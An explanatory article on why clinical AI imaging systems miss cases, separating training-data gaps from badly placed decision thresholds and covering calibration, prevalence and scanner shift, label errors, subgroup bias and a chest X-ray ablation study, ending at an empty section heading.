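# Why clinical AI systems miss abnormal cases: training data, decision thresholds and the clinical response

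## How a clinical AI system comes to miss a case

Clinical AI systems are programs that analyse medical data, most often images, and mark patients who may have a particular condition. Hospitals use them to move urgent scans up a radiologist's queue or to check a human reading, and some researchers propose using them to select which images a specialist needs to see. Most of their models are neural networks, which learn to tell diseased from healthy cases by adjusting a very large number of internal settings to fit examples that people have labelled. All of these systems sometimes fail to mark a patient who has the condition, which is called a missed case or false negative. People usually first suspect that the model was trained on too few examples of that kind of case, or that the cut-off for raising an alert is too high. These two problems need different fixes, and many misses have other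 causes.

### From the scanner to the screen

*Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool* (Mabit, Lepoittevin and colleagues, 2025) describes an 83-year-old man who came to the emergency department of the university hospital in Poitiers, France, after a minor fall. He was fully conscious, but a CT scan of his head showed a little blood in the ventricles, the fluid-filled cavities of the brain. The hospital's AI system, the commercial product qER, did not flag it. He spent four days under observation in the neurosurgery unit and went home without an operation.

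A CT scanner produces a stack of cross-sectional images, called slices. qER converts the stack into a standard set of images, and a neural network gives each slice a probability of bleeding. A final step combines the slices into one result for the whole scan. Such a result is based on a score, which rises with the model's estimated likelihood of the abnormality. The system flags a case only if its score is at or above a set value, called the decision threshold or operating point.

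In Poitiers the radiologist's workstation then displayed either marked-up images with a report or, for an unflagged scan, a report with the words "no findings". The wording was the same whether the score fell just short of the threshold or was close to zero. Castilla, D'Amorim and colleagues (2025) tested TRIA, a Brazilian system for chest X-rays, in *External Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Triaging System for Chest X-Rays*. TRIA draws a heatmap of the suspicious region only when the score exceeds the threshold, so the reader can't tell from it when a score fell just short. The Poitiers investigators had no access to qER's full specifications or training details, and they listed the possible remedies side by side: more atypical bleeds in the training data, a heavier penalty for false negatives during training, cleaner images, and a different threshold.

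### What the counts measure

The man was one of 682 people with head injuries in the study. Two radiologists who had not seen the AI output reviewed every scan and settled their disagreements by discussion. Their verdict was the reference standard, the evidence treated as the truth about a case.

| | Bleed | No bleed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 87 | 46 | 133 |
| Not flagged | 11 | 538 | 549 |
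| Total | 98 | 584 | 682 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the system flags, here 87 of 98, or 88.8%. The 83-year-old is one of the 11 it missed. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it leaves unflagged, here 538 of 584, or 92.1%. Of the unflagged patients, 98% had no bleed, but that figure is high partly because most patients in the sample had none. If the system had flagged nobody, the figure would still have been 86%.

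Sensitivity and specificity both belong to one particular threshold. Lower it, and sensitivity goes up while specificity goes down. The AUC, short for "area under the curve", removes the threshold from the picture: it is the probability that a random diseased case scores higher than a random healthy one, so that 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. A regulatory summary that the consultancy Innolitics publishes, on a system that looks for collapsed vertebrae in chest X-rays, has a neat example. The model's AUC was 0.954. With the threshold at 0.3849 its sensitivity was 89.3% and its specificity 89.0%; with the threshold at 0.4834 they were 85.3% and 90.9%. The model was the same in both cases, yet at the higher setting about 40 more of every 1,000 patients with a fracture would go unflagged. (A reported AUC needs a second look now and then. The figure of 0.9 for qER matches the plain average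 of its sensitivity and specificity, which is what one gets from yes-or-no outputs instead of scores, and an AUC of that kind does depend on the threshold.)

Calibration is how closely a model's predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies. Among patients to whom a well-calibrated model gives a 20% probability, about one in five has the condition. A model can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated. *Performance of federated versus centralized learning for mammography classification* reports adequate ranking on older film mammograms but too many false alarms at a fixed cut-off of 0.5. Recalibration adjusts the scores or the threshold without changing what the model has learned, whereas retraining fits the model again on new or different data.

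### A gap in the training or a threshold in the wrong place

A clinical AI system can miss a case because of a training-data gap or a threshold error, and either can produce the same miss rate. In a training-data gap, the model has had too few examples of a kind of case to learn to recognise it, or the examples were unrepresentative or wrongly labelled. Such cases then score in the same range as healthy patients, so no threshold can catch them without also flagging many healthy people. In a threshold error, the scores separate the cases from healthy ones well enough, but the cut-off is set at a level that misses them.

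*Threshold optimization in AI chest radiography analysis* (Rudolph, Huemmer and colleagues, 2025) describes a clear candidate for the second. The Munich team, which included staff of Siemens Healthineers, studied a chest X-ray system whose developer had set the threshold for pleural effusion, fluid around the lung, at 0.145. An expert reader found effusions in 47 of 200 sampled outpatients. The system flagged 22 of these at the default threshold, a sensitivity of 46.8%, and 41 at a threshold of 0.009, a sensitivity of 87.2%. The model had therefore scored most of the missed effusions higher than most of the healthy chests. Among inpatients, sensitivity at the default threshold was 76.3%. Inpatients and outpatients are subgroups, meaning sets of cases that share a feature, such as a disease subtype, a scanner, an age band or an ethnic group.

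Whether 0.145 was an error is harder to say. At the lower threshold, specificity in the outpatient sample fell from 98.0% to 69.3%, and the share of X-rays that triggered an alert, among all 3,619 outpatient X-rays from one year, rose from 10.6% to 44.0%. Rudolph and colleagues treat that threshold as the lowest that could be justified. *Beyond overall accuracy*, an article on tuberculosis screening, rightly calls a threshold a policy for allocating resources. In its example, a programme in the Philippines, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.68 increased the estimated share of laboratory tests saved from 24.9% to 41.9% and the estimated share of cases missed from 4.4% to 10.0%. These are rough estimates, because most people with a negative AI result never had the laboratory test. A programme short of tests might accept that trade-off, and its threshold would then cause missed cases even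 though nobody had set it by mistake.

### Why rare cases are exposed to both

Training sets contain fewer examples of rarer diseases. Of the 275,399 chest X-rays used to train TRIA, NeuralMed's X-ray classifier, 32,053 showed an opacity, 4,521 a pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) and 2,483 a consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or pus). On 1,045 X-rays from a hospital that had supplied no training data, consolidation had the lowest AUC, 0.775, which Castilla and colleagues attribute to the small number of examples. But AUC did not consistently rise with the number of examples in their results. Pneumothorax, with fewer than twice as many examples as consolidation, reached 0.955, while masses and nodules, with 14,527, reached only 0.839. Performance evidently also depends on how distinctive a finding looks and how much of it survives processing. TRIA shrinks each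 X-ray to 75 by 75 pixels before classifying it, which can erase a small nodule. NeuralMed funded the study.

The threshold adds a second disadvantage. Developers often choose the threshold that maximises the sum of sensitivity and specificity (Youden's index), with both calculated over all cases together. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 patients with a disease have an unusual form of it. A threshold that catches 95% of the ordinary cases and none of the unusual ones still has an overall sensitivity of 93.1%, and few people would suspect a problem from that figure. The same averaging happens across equipment. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, the best threshold for one product was 16 on Philips machines, 30 on GE and 37 on Siemens.

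A hospital that wants to check the threshold on its own patients will have few rare cases to test it on. When NeuralMed installs TRIA at a new site, it typically surveys 300 consecutive examinations. According to unpublished company data, several of these surveys contained no effusions, nodules or pneumothoraces, so they could not be used to measure sensitivity for those conditions.

### Causes that are neither

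Some cases count as missed only because of the criteria used to label them. *The Stockholm Pilot study for Lung cancer Screening (Stockholm PLUS)* ran an AI system on 990 scans and found 29 in which the system overlooked a lesion or rated one too low, a false-negative rate of 14%. All 29 were negative when the investigators reclassified them under criteria from 2025. None of the cancers that doctors had treated by then was among the 29.

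Labels can also be too narrow. In *Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases*, Park, Oh and colleagues (2026) had three eye specialists grade 6,904 photographs of the retina on a form with no option for "other abnormality". The AI system wrongly passed 12 images as free of its target diseases. Three of these showed damage from severe short-sightedness, which the graders had apparently labelled as the nearest available option, age-related macular degeneration. Park and colleagues, whose first author works for the software's maker, attribute most of the apparent loss of sensitivity to this kind of labelling. Three of 12 images is weak evidence for "most", and two others showed geographic atrophy, a late form of true macular degeneration. In the same study, lowering the threshold recovered some cases of diabetic eye disease with little downside, but hardly any cases of macular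 degeneration.

A patient may also have a condition that the system was not designed to detect. The Korean regulator had approved the retinal software for three diseases, so it can fail to flag a patient with glaucoma even when it works as intended. Innolitics' *Annalise Enterprise CXR Triage Trauma* summarizes another clearance, which limits a chest X-ray product to adults and two findings and excludes using it to rule out critical findings.

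An AI system can also miss a case because of the image it receives. The clearest evidence is *Inconsistency of AI in intracranial aneurysm detection with varying dose*, in which investigators scanned an artificial head containing aneurysms 126 times, changing only the radiation dose and the reconstruction method. Nine scans came back negative, although the aneurysms, the model and its threshold stayed the same. In *Improving pediatric hip fracture detection using deep learning*, low image quality or a cut-off field of view hid fracture lines in some of the five children's fractures that the model missed. Sometimes the necessary image exists but the software does not use it. Kromrey, Steiner and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Spectrum*, found that a commercial chest X-ray product analysed only the frontal view. They attribute missed vertebral fractures and small effusions to this, since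 both show best from the side.

Other lesions are hard for human readers to detect too. Of 15 neck fractures that an AI system missed in *Multicenter, Multinational, and Multivendor Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Application*, seven were in scans on which the first two radiologists had disagreed. But systems also miss more obvious lesions. In *Detection of basal cell carcinoma on whole-slide images from Mohs micrographic surgery*, an expert reviewed 22 missed skin cancers from one hospital. Six contained only tiny spots of tumour, but in 16 the tumour was clearly detectable. The investigators suspect that differences in scanners, tissue preparation and the age of the slides were responsible. Such a difference between the cases a system was built on and those it is now used on is called a distribution shift.

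Finally, a patient may go undiagnosed even when the system detects the abnormality. In Poitiers, a radiology report described one scan as normal although it showed a bleed that qER had flagged. This happened on the day shift, when radiologists had access to the AI result, but it is unknown whether anyone looked at it. For 67 scans at the hospital, no AI report reached the archive, and a doctor who takes the absence of an alert for a negative result would misread all of them.

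### Who can change what

Normally, only the manufacturer can retrain the model, because the manufacturer holds the training data and regulators oversee what it may change after approval. In the United States, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) covers such changes.

Whether users can adjust the threshold depends on the product and even the version. Schweikhard, Kosanke and colleagues (2024), in *Doctor's Orders*, tested InferRead DR Chest, a Chinese product, in a version that had an adjustable threshold and displayed a probability for every abnormality. Kromrey and colleagues, at the same German hospital, later used a version that gave users no access to the probabilities or cut-offs. *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography* had to test two products at their factory settings for much the same reason. A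 hospital without this access can measure its misses but cannot tell whether a lower threshold would have caught them. *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI* recommends that hospitals test each product on their own patients, adjust thresholds where needed, and recalibrate where the product supports it and the law allows. Many buyers lack the access they would need to adjust thresholds or recalibrate.

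The clinician at the workstation cannot change the model or the threshold, but can decide how to use the output. The clinician can still read the scan with full attention despite a "no findings" report, or order another test because the patient looks ill. The workflow that Park and colleagues simulated would remove even these options, because no specialist would see the images that the AI system passes as negative.

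### The kinds of evidence

The screen rarely shows why a system missed a case, so researchers investigate the cause in several ways. Theorists assume a cause and derive the pattern of scores it would produce. Experimenters change either the training data or the threshold and hold the other fixed. This is the most direct test available, but it is usually done on models that no hospital uses. Auditors search stored cases for subgroups with low sensitivity. Studies of deployed systems follow one product across scanners, hospitals or software updates, where several things tend to change at once. Incident reports and case reviews describe a single miss in detail, but often omit the score. Trials with clinicians vary whether the reader sees the AI output to measure how many of the system's misses a person catches.

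## What theory allows one to infer from a miss

The only certain fact about a missed case is that its score was below the threshold. To learn more about why it was missed, one can assume a cause, work out what scores patients would then receive, and check whether a different cause would produce the same scores, which it quite often would. This check needs little mathematics and shows which further observations are worth collecting.

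### The curve and the point on it

The usual tool is the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, which plots sensitivity against the false alarm rate for every possible threshold. The false alarm rate is the share of healthy patients whom the system flags, or 100% minus specificity. The curve runs from 0% on both axes, where the threshold is so high that the system flags nobody, to 100% on both, where it flags everybody. The AUC is the area under this curve.

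Moving the threshold moves the system along the curve, and no threshold can reach a point above it. Getting above the curve requires changing the model or supplying it with better images. The curve also depends on the patients, so the same model can have one curve for ordinary tumours and a lower one for an unusual kind.

The ROC curve depends only on the order of the scores. Roberts, Hazan and colleagues (2023), in *The curious case of the test set AUROC*, point out that a change that keeps all cases in the same order leaves the curve unchanged, even if it moves every score across the threshold. A developer can therefore report the same excellent AUC at two hospitals even though the threshold chosen at one is useless at the other. Roberts and colleagues want developers to also report how far sensitivity and specificity drift at fixed thresholds.

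### Two causes with the same miss rate

Suppose the scores of healthy patients follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, written N(0,1). The scores of patients with the common form of a disease follow N(2,1), and the system flags every score of 1 or more. It catches 84% of the common cases and falsely flags 16% of healthy patients.

In Case A, some patients have a rare subtype whose scores follow N(1,1), perhaps because the model saw few examples of it in training. Half of these patients score below the threshold. Lowering the threshold to 0 raises sensitivity for the subtype to 84%, but the system then flags half of all healthy people.

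In Case B, the hospital has bought a new scanner whose images lower every score by 1. Healthy patients now score N(−1,1) and patients with the common disease N(1,1). Sensitivity is again 50%, but the false alarm rate has dropped to 2.3%. Lowering the threshold to 0 restores both original figures.

| | Healthy scores | Diseased scores | AUC | Sensitivity and false alarms, threshold 1 | Sensitivity and false alarms, threshold 0 |
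|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common disease, old scanner | N(0,1) | N(2,1) | 0.92 | 84%, 16% | 98%, 50% |
| Case A: rare subtype | N(0,1) | N(1,1) | 0.76 | 50%, 16% | 84%, 50% |
| Case B: new scanner | N(−1,1) | N(1,1) | 0.92 | 50%, 2.3% | 84%, 16% |

The missed patients' scores cannot be used to tell A from B. The sick score N(1,1) in both cases, so even the exact scores of every missed patient would have the same distribution. A and B differ only in the scores of healthy patients, whom a review of misses would normally leave out. Healthy patients are plentiful, and the average of 30 of their scores has a standard error of about 0.18, so a shift of a full point would be easy to detect.

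Cases A and B also differ in which patients the new threshold applies to. In Case B, the hospital knows which scanner took an image and can give that scanner its own threshold. In Case A, nobody knows that a patient has the rare subtype until after the diagnosis, so the lower threshold has to apply to everyone. In a group of 1,000 people with 20 sick patients, one of whom has the rare subtype, moving the threshold from 1 to 0 adds about 334 false alarms and finds about three more patients, or roughly 115 false alarms for each additional patient. Most of these additional patients have the common form.

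Something close to Case B happens with real scanners. In *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023) trained a model to find breast cancer on mammograms and set its threshold so that sensitivity equalled specificity on images from a Hologic machine. On machines from three other makers, the AUC held up but the balance between sensitivity and specificity shifted. The worst result was on an IMS Giotto machine in Hungary, where Youden's index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) was 0.295. In Case B, the index is 0.48 before the threshold changes and 0.68 afterwards.

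The team, which included staff of the mammography company Kheiron, then matched the new scores to the old ones by rank, so that a score at the 90th percentile on the new machine became the 90th-percentile score on the reference machine. Using 250 examinations without diagnoses was enough to raise the index on the Giotto machine to 0.651. The index barely changed on the Siemens and GE machines, so the correction there mainly exchanged one kind of error for the other. Matching by rank also assumes that cancer is about equally common among the examinations from both machines. If cancer is more common at the new site, the method will lower the extra high scores as if the scanner had caused them.

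### Where the threshold should lie

Whether a threshold is too high depends on what the two kinds of error cost. Suppose that a model gives a patient a calibrated probability *p* of disease. Leaving the patient unflagged has an expected cost of *p* × C_FN, where C_FN is the cost of a missed case. Flagging the patient has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_FP, where C_FP is the cost of a false alarm. Flagging is the cheaper choice once *p* exceeds

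C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If a missed cancer is 19 times as bad as a needless second reading, the threshold should be 1/20, or 5%. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold should be 10%. The threshold should be 50% only if the two errors are equally bad, and few doctors would say they are.

Yet a two-class classifier uses a 50% threshold by default when it picks the more probable class. In *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023), Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues reviewed 53 publications that used certain public medical image collections. About three quarters did not mention how they turned scores into decisions, which Godau and colleagues take to mean that they picked the most probable class. Only one mentioned recalibration.

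People can rarely put a number on how bad a miss or a false alarm is, but one can use the formula in reverse to find the ratio that a threshold implies. In the worked example, a score of 1 is equally common among healthy patients and those with the common disease, so it doesn't change the odds. If 2% of patients are sick, a patient who scores 1 has a 2% probability of disease. A threshold of 1 is therefore right for someone who thinks a miss is 49 times as bad as a false alarm. A hospital can calculate the ratio its own threshold implies and ask its clinicians whether they accept it. If they would have named a much higher ratio, the threshold is too high for them, even if the developer chose it carefully for someone else.

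### When the disease becomes more or less common

A probability that is calibrated in one population is wrong in another where the disease is more common. If only the prevalence has changed, and the disease still looks the same on the images, the correction is simple. It uses odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), and writes π for the share of patients who are sick:

new odds = old odds × [π_new/(1 − π_new)] ÷ [π_old/(1 − π_old)].

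Suppose a developer calibrated a model in a screening programme where 2% of people had the disease. A referral clinic where 10% have it now uses the model with a threshold of 10%. The model gives a patient a probability of 4%, so the system does not flag them. Correcting for the clinic's higher prevalence multiplies the odds by 5.4, which raises the probability to about 18%, so the system should have flagged the patient. Lowering the threshold on the uncorrected probabilities from 10% to 2% would have the same effect. The ROC curve is the same in both settings, so comparing AUCs would not reveal the problem.

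Godau and colleagues tested corrections of this kind on 30 public image-classification tasks. They calibrated models on one mix of classes and then changed the mix, up to a ratio of ten to one. Thresholds tuned on the original data were no longer suitable after the change. Recalibrating for the new prevalence reduced the expected loss by 25% on average, with all errors weighted equally, and required only an estimate of that prevalence, with no newly labelled images. These changes were simulated on stored data, whereas in a hospital the patients and machines tend to change along with the prevalence. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), which concerns early cancer of the oesophagus, still describes prevalence shift as a problem that common model development methods do not adequately address.

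Applying the prevalence correction to the wrong problem can cause more missed cases. Fewer sick patients and a scanner that lowers scores both bring the average score down. A hospital that mistook Case B for a healthier population would scale its probabilities down further, and sensitivity would fall below 50%. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) presents a method to tell the two apart. It estimates the new prevalence from the model's outputs, resamples the old images to match it, and then compares old and new images through a second network that was not trained on the diagnosis. Any difference that remains must come from the images or the kind of patient. The second network matters because a change of equipment may not be detectable from scores alone. With 250 mammography examinations, a comparison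 of scores detected only 25% of scanner changes, while nearly all the networks that compared images detected at least 80%.

In screening, simple arithmetic may be enough to tell whether a fall in the average score comes from fewer patients being sick or from something else. In the worked example, 2% of patients are sick and score 2 points higher than the rest, and the average score is 0.04. If the disease vanished, the average would fall by only 0.04, so a fall of a full point must have another cause. The two explanations are much harder to separate on a ward where 40% of patients are sick.

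### Groups with different prevalence

A correct model with a sensible threshold can still miss a far larger share of sick patients in one group than in another. In the earlier example, healthy scores follow N(0,1), diseased scores follow N(2,1), and the system flags patients whose calibrated probability of disease is at least 10%. In a group where 10% are sick, a patient reaches that probability at a score of 1, and the system catches 84% of the sick with a false alarm rate of 16%. In a group where 2% are sick, a patient needs a score of 1.85, and the system catches only 56% of the sick with a false alarm rate of 3%. The model separates sick from healthy equally well in both groups, and the relative harm of a miss and a false alarm is the same. Case B also combines a higher miss rate with a lower false alarm rate, so this pattern alone does not prove that anything is wrong with the scores.

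This ambiguity is behind a dispute about chest X-rays. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, found that models wrongly classified patients in under-served groups as healthy more often, and as ill less often, than other patients. They argued that random error would have raised both rates, so the models must be selectively underdiagnosing these groups. Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, replied that the same pattern also appears when groups differ in age or prevalence and share one threshold. In one of the datasets, 7% to 9% of X-rays from women over 40 were labelled "no finding", depending on race, compared with 14% to 21% of those from women under 40. The original argument rules out random error alone, but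 Bernhardt and colleagues are right that several other explanations remain.

*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) examined 117 chest X-ray models, each with a single threshold for all patients. When all hospitals were pooled, the AUC differed significantly between race groups in 40 models, but it did not differ significantly in any model within either of the two hospitals that recorded race. The false alarm rate did differ significantly between race groups within these hospitals, in 107 models at one and 54 at the other, by a median of 12 and 6 per 100 X-rays without the finding, respectively. Lotfinia and colleagues suggest that developers and hospitals look at the threshold for each group before they retrain a model.

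Pooling alone can create an AUC difference. If half the patients in Case B come from the old scanner and half from the new one, the pooled AUC is 0.90, although it is 0.92 on each machine. But smaller samples may also explain part of the fall from 40 models to none. At the first hospital, the test could typically detect an AUC gap only if it was about 0.08 or larger. It would probably have detected the gap of 0.16 in Case A, but might not have detected a gap of 0.08. Sensitivity also did not differ significantly between race groups at either hospital, so the study is better evidence about false alarms than about misses.

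### Why a model separates some cases poorly

In Case A the scores of the rare subtype overlap heavily with those of healthy patients, and that could have several causes. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, offer a way to sort them. Imagine training the same kind of model many times, each time on a fresh sample of patients, and taking the majority verdict of all these models on each new patient. Then the average error in a group splits into three parts:

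error = noise + bias + variance.

Noise is the error that even the best possible prediction from the available data would make. Bias, which here has nothing to do with prejudice, comes from the difference between the majority verdict and that best prediction. Variance comes from individual models straying from the majority verdict because each happened to see different patients. (Where the majority is wrong, straying helps, and the variance there counts with a minus sign.)

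More examples reduce variance, and a more flexible model can reduce bias. Reducing noise requires a different measurement, such as a side view or a CT scan in imaging, because the information is missing from the data. Sometimes the original image has the information but the software discards it, as TRIA may do with small nodules when it shrinks an X-ray. A simple check is to show an expert exactly the image that the model received. If the expert sees the lesion, the information was there. If not, it may still have been there, since a model may be able to use patterns that people do not notice.

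To find out whether more data would help, a developer can train the model on larger and larger samples and plot the error in each group. Chen and colleagues describe these learning curves with the formula

error = α*n*^(−β) + δ,

where *n* is the number of training examples, α and β describe how much error there is to remove and how fast it goes, and δ is the floor that remains with unlimited data. Suppose that a model misses 30% of a subtype after 100 examples, 20% after 400 and 15% after 1,600. The gap to a floor of 10% halves each time the data quadruple, so collecting more is worthwhile. If the figures are 30%, 29% and 28.5%, the floor is near 28%, and more examples of the same sort will achieve almost nothing. Real curves are less tidy, and Chen and colleagues warn that the floor is hard to estimate from samples of practical size.

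Chen and colleagues tried the method on the notes of 25,879 intensive-care patients, from which a model predicted who would die in hospital. Some of the differences in error between ethnic groups shrank as the training set grew. But Hispanic patients, who made up 3.4% of the sample, had the lowest error of all five groups, lower than White patients, who made up 70.8%. Having few examples of a group is therefore not enough to conclude that the model performs badly on it. Among cancer patients, the error ranged from 12% to 30% between ethnic groups, and Chen and colleagues suggest collecting either more such cases or more information about each patient.

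Learning curves have two weaknesses for diagnosing a miss. First, the decomposition works on the final yes-or-no output, so a badly placed threshold counts as bias. To assess the model alone, a developer can plot the AUC, or sensitivity at a fixed false alarm rate. Second, the curves estimate only the value of more data of the same kind. In Case B, more images from the old scanner, however many, might not reduce the misses on the new one. A developer could conclude from the flat curve that more data cannot help, although images from the new scanner might well do so.

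### What one miss can establish, and what thirty cases can

Suppose a hospital learns that the system missed one patient with the rare subtype. The chance of a miss would be 16% if the model handled the subtype as well as the common form, and it is 50% in Case A. The miss is therefore about three times as likely if the model has a problem with the subtype, which is weak evidence of one. Even this overstates the evidence, because the miss brought this patient to the hospital's attention, while nobody had a reason to look at the patients with the same subtype whom the system caught. Without knowing how many of those there were, the hospital can infer little from the miss.

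The patient's score is only weak evidence of why the model missed the case. People tend to read a near miss as a sign that the threshold was slightly too high, and a very low score as a sign that the model failed to recognize the disease. In the worked example, 58% of ordinary misses of the common disease fall within half a point of the threshold, compared with 38% of misses in both Case A and Case B. A near miss therefore points weakly to ordinary bad luck, but it doesn't help distinguish between the other two explanations.

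Showing that a system has a low miss rate takes many cases. If a system misses none of *n* cases, the highest miss rate compatible with this at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), a formula that *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives for side effects in small trials. For 30 cases it gives 9.5%, and the quick approximation 3/*n* gives 10%. So a hospital that has tested a system on 30 patients with a rare cancer and seen no misses can't rule out a miss rate of nearly one in ten. Bringing the limit below 1% would take 299 cases without a miss. If one patient in 1,000 has the cancer, the hospital would need to examine about 300,000 people to find that many cases.

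*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* suggests asking how thoroughly people looked for harm whenever they report that none occurred. This matters for clinical AI because a miss becomes known only if somebody later finds the disease, and patients whom nobody follows up will be counted as healthy.

A small sample can also make an ordinary subgroup look bad. If the usual miss rate is 16%, chance alone produces five or more misses in ten cases only 1.3% of the time, so that result would be alarming in a single subgroup chosen in advance. But if an auditor checks 50 separate subgroups of ten cases, all with the usual miss rate, there is a 47% chance that at least one will have five or more misses. The gap between the best and the worst group is never negative, so some gap will appear even when all groups are equal. At one of the hospitals that Lotfinia and colleagues studied, the AUC difference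 expected between race groups by chance alone was 0.046 in the typical model, and the observed difference was 0.060.

### Cause and remedy need separate names

In Case B, a miss can come from both the training data and the threshold. If the developer had no images from the new scanner, the training data had a gap. But the scores still separate sick from healthy patients as well as before, and changing the threshold fully corrects the problem. Retraining the model with images from the new scanner might also work, but it would take longer and only the developer could do it. The mammography product whose best threshold differed between manufacturers' machines may be in the same position.

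The mismatch also occurs the other way round. In Case A the model is at fault because of a gap in its training data, but a hospital where a radiologist can take a second look in a few seconds might sensibly lower the threshold and accept the false alarms while it waits for a better model. This change would not show that the old threshold had been a mistake.

Wrong labels fit neither description well. If doctors have often overlooked a disease in one group of patients, the training data will contain images of it marked as healthy, and more data from the same source will repeat the error. Bernhardt and colleagues argue that no threshold can correct this and that relabelling the images is the most effective remedy, perhaps the only one. The problem is also hard to detect, because test data usually come from the same source. A model that misses the disease in that group will match the wrong labels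 and may appear to perform equally well for everyone, while a model that correctly finds it will seem to raise false alarms. ROC curves don't reveal the problem because they are calculated from the same labels.

Real misses may well have more than one cause. A scanner might lower every score by 1 and also blur small lesions, so that sick patients score only 1.5 points above healthy ones instead of 2. At the old threshold, sensitivity would fall from 84% to 31%. Lowering the threshold by 1 would restore the original false alarm rate and raise sensitivity to 69%, recovering about seven tenths of the loss. Recovering the rest would require sharper images or a retrained model. Statisticians have formal tests for deciding when recalibration is enough.

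## Experiments that change the training or the threshold separately

Researchers who train their own models can change the model and its threshold separately, which hospitals can rarely do. Because these researchers work with stored images whose diagnoses are known, they can also count the false alarms that each change causes.

### A ladder of six steps

*Who Gets Missed in the Tail?* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) examines the stage at which a chest X-ray system misses patients with rare findings. The study used two public collections. The VinDr-CXR test set has 1,500 X-rays, with 56 positive cases across five rare findings. The MIMIC-CXR test set has 78,946 X-rays, with 2,889 positive cases across 13 rare findings.

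The experiment has six steps, M1 to M6, all with the same network design. M1 is ordinary training. M2 reduces the influence of easy negative examples, and M3 adds extra weight for rare findings. M4 is a comparison model whose training concentrates on whichever patient group it handles worst. M5 uses M2's method and gives extra weight to rare combinations of finding and patient group, such as a rare finding in older women. M6 applies new thresholds to M5's scores for the rare findings, without further training.

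For M1 to M5, Pham and colleagues chose the thresholds that gave the best F1 on separate validation images. F1 is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and precision, where precision is the share of flags that are correct. It doesn't account for how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. For M6, they chose each rare finding's threshold to maximize sensitivity in the worst-served patient group, provided that at least 5% of flags were correct. M5 and M6 score each X-ray identically, so any difference in their misses must come from the threshold.

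| Step | Change | Rare findings missed, VinDr-CXR | Rare findings missed, MIMIC-CXR |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | Ordinary training | 66.5% | 85.9% |
| M2 | Less weight on easy negatives | 55.1% | 86.4% |
| M3 | M2 plus weight on rare findings | 61.4% | 85.1% |
| M4 | Focus on the worst-served group | 54.0% | 88.8% |
| M5 | M2 plus weight on rare finding and group pairs | 47.1% | 86.6% |
| M6 | Scores of M5, new thresholds | 26.9% | 74.1% |

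On VinDr-CXR, the changes in training from M1 to M5 and the change in threshold from M5 to M6 each lowered the miss rate by about 20 percentage points. When Pham and colleagues repeatedly resampled the test images, the 95% interval for the threshold effect was wide, from 4 to 35 points. The training effect is harder to isolate than the threshold effect because each of the first five models had its own thresholds. But the ranking of rare cases did improve between M1 and M5, with average precision, which doesn't depend on a threshold, rising from 0.484 to 0.558.

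On MIMIC-CXR, none of the changes in training moved the miss rate by more than three points, and M4 made it worse. New thresholds lowered it by 8 to 13 points for all five models, but M6 still missed about three quarters of the rare findings. The average precision for rare findings was only 0.067, so the scores of most of these cases were mixed in with those of many healthy ones, as in Case A of the worked example. Part of the difference between the two collections comes from the rule for M6, which was harder to satisfy on MIMIC-CXR. A typical rare finding appears in about 0.3% of the MIMIC-CXR images and 0.7% of the VinDr-CXR images, so a precision of 5% requires better separation on MIMIC-CXR.

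### What the extra detections cost

On VinDr-CXR, M5 produced 4.9 rare-finding flags per 100 X-rays and M6 produced 38.9 (one X-ray can carry several flags). Pham and colleagues also tried a version that required 10% of flags to be correct. It produced 18.2 flags per 100 X-rays and missed 31.3% of rare findings. Moving from that version to M6 more than doubled the flags and lowered the miss rate by only another 4.4 percentage points.

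On MIMIC-CXR, the same intermediate setting raised flags from 6.4 to 7.1 per 100 X-rays and cut the miss rate from 86.6% to 81.1%. Few hospitals would object to that trade-off, so the F1 thresholds were probably too high. Going on to M6 required 19.3 flags per 100 X-rays, which is much harder to justify, and Pham and colleagues leave that choice to clinical policy.

### The results for each finding

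Detection of the rare findings improved by very different amounts. On VinDr-CXR, the miss rate fell from 89.5% to 15.8% for calcification (19 cases), from 37.5% to zero for interstitial lung disease (16 cases), and from 81.8% to 9.1% for consolidation (11 cases). It changed little for pneumothorax (7 cases). Atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, had only 3 cases, too few for any conclusion.

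These figures appear to cover the whole ladder, not just the change in threshold. The overall miss rate is the simple average of the rates for the five findings. The starting figures above can't be M5's, because no possible results for pneumothorax and atelectasis would produce its average of 47.1%. They fit M1's average of 66.5% exactly if M1 missed four of seven pneumothoraces and two of three cases of atelectasis. The miss rate for calcification therefore fell sharply after changes to both training and threshold, and the published figures do not show how much each contributed.

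By the same arithmetic, M6 missed three pneumothoraces and two cases of atelectasis. In total, M1 missed 38 of the 56 cases and M6 missed nine, or 16%. M6's headline miss rate of 26.9% is higher because it gives three cases of atelectasis as much weight as 19 calcifications. Catching one more of those three would have lowered it by nearly seven percentage points. M6 raised about 584 flags to catch 47 cases, so roughly one flag in 12 was correct.

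The results for patient groups are even less reliable. M6's miss rate in the worse-served sex was 15.7%, lower than its average of 26.9% for all patients, probably because many of the missed cases were among the 51% of test images without usable information on sex. Age was missing for 69%. Pham and colleagues also used only one network design, and they present the ladder as a way to measure where misses arise, not as a system for hospitals to use.

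### A retinal system at two thresholds

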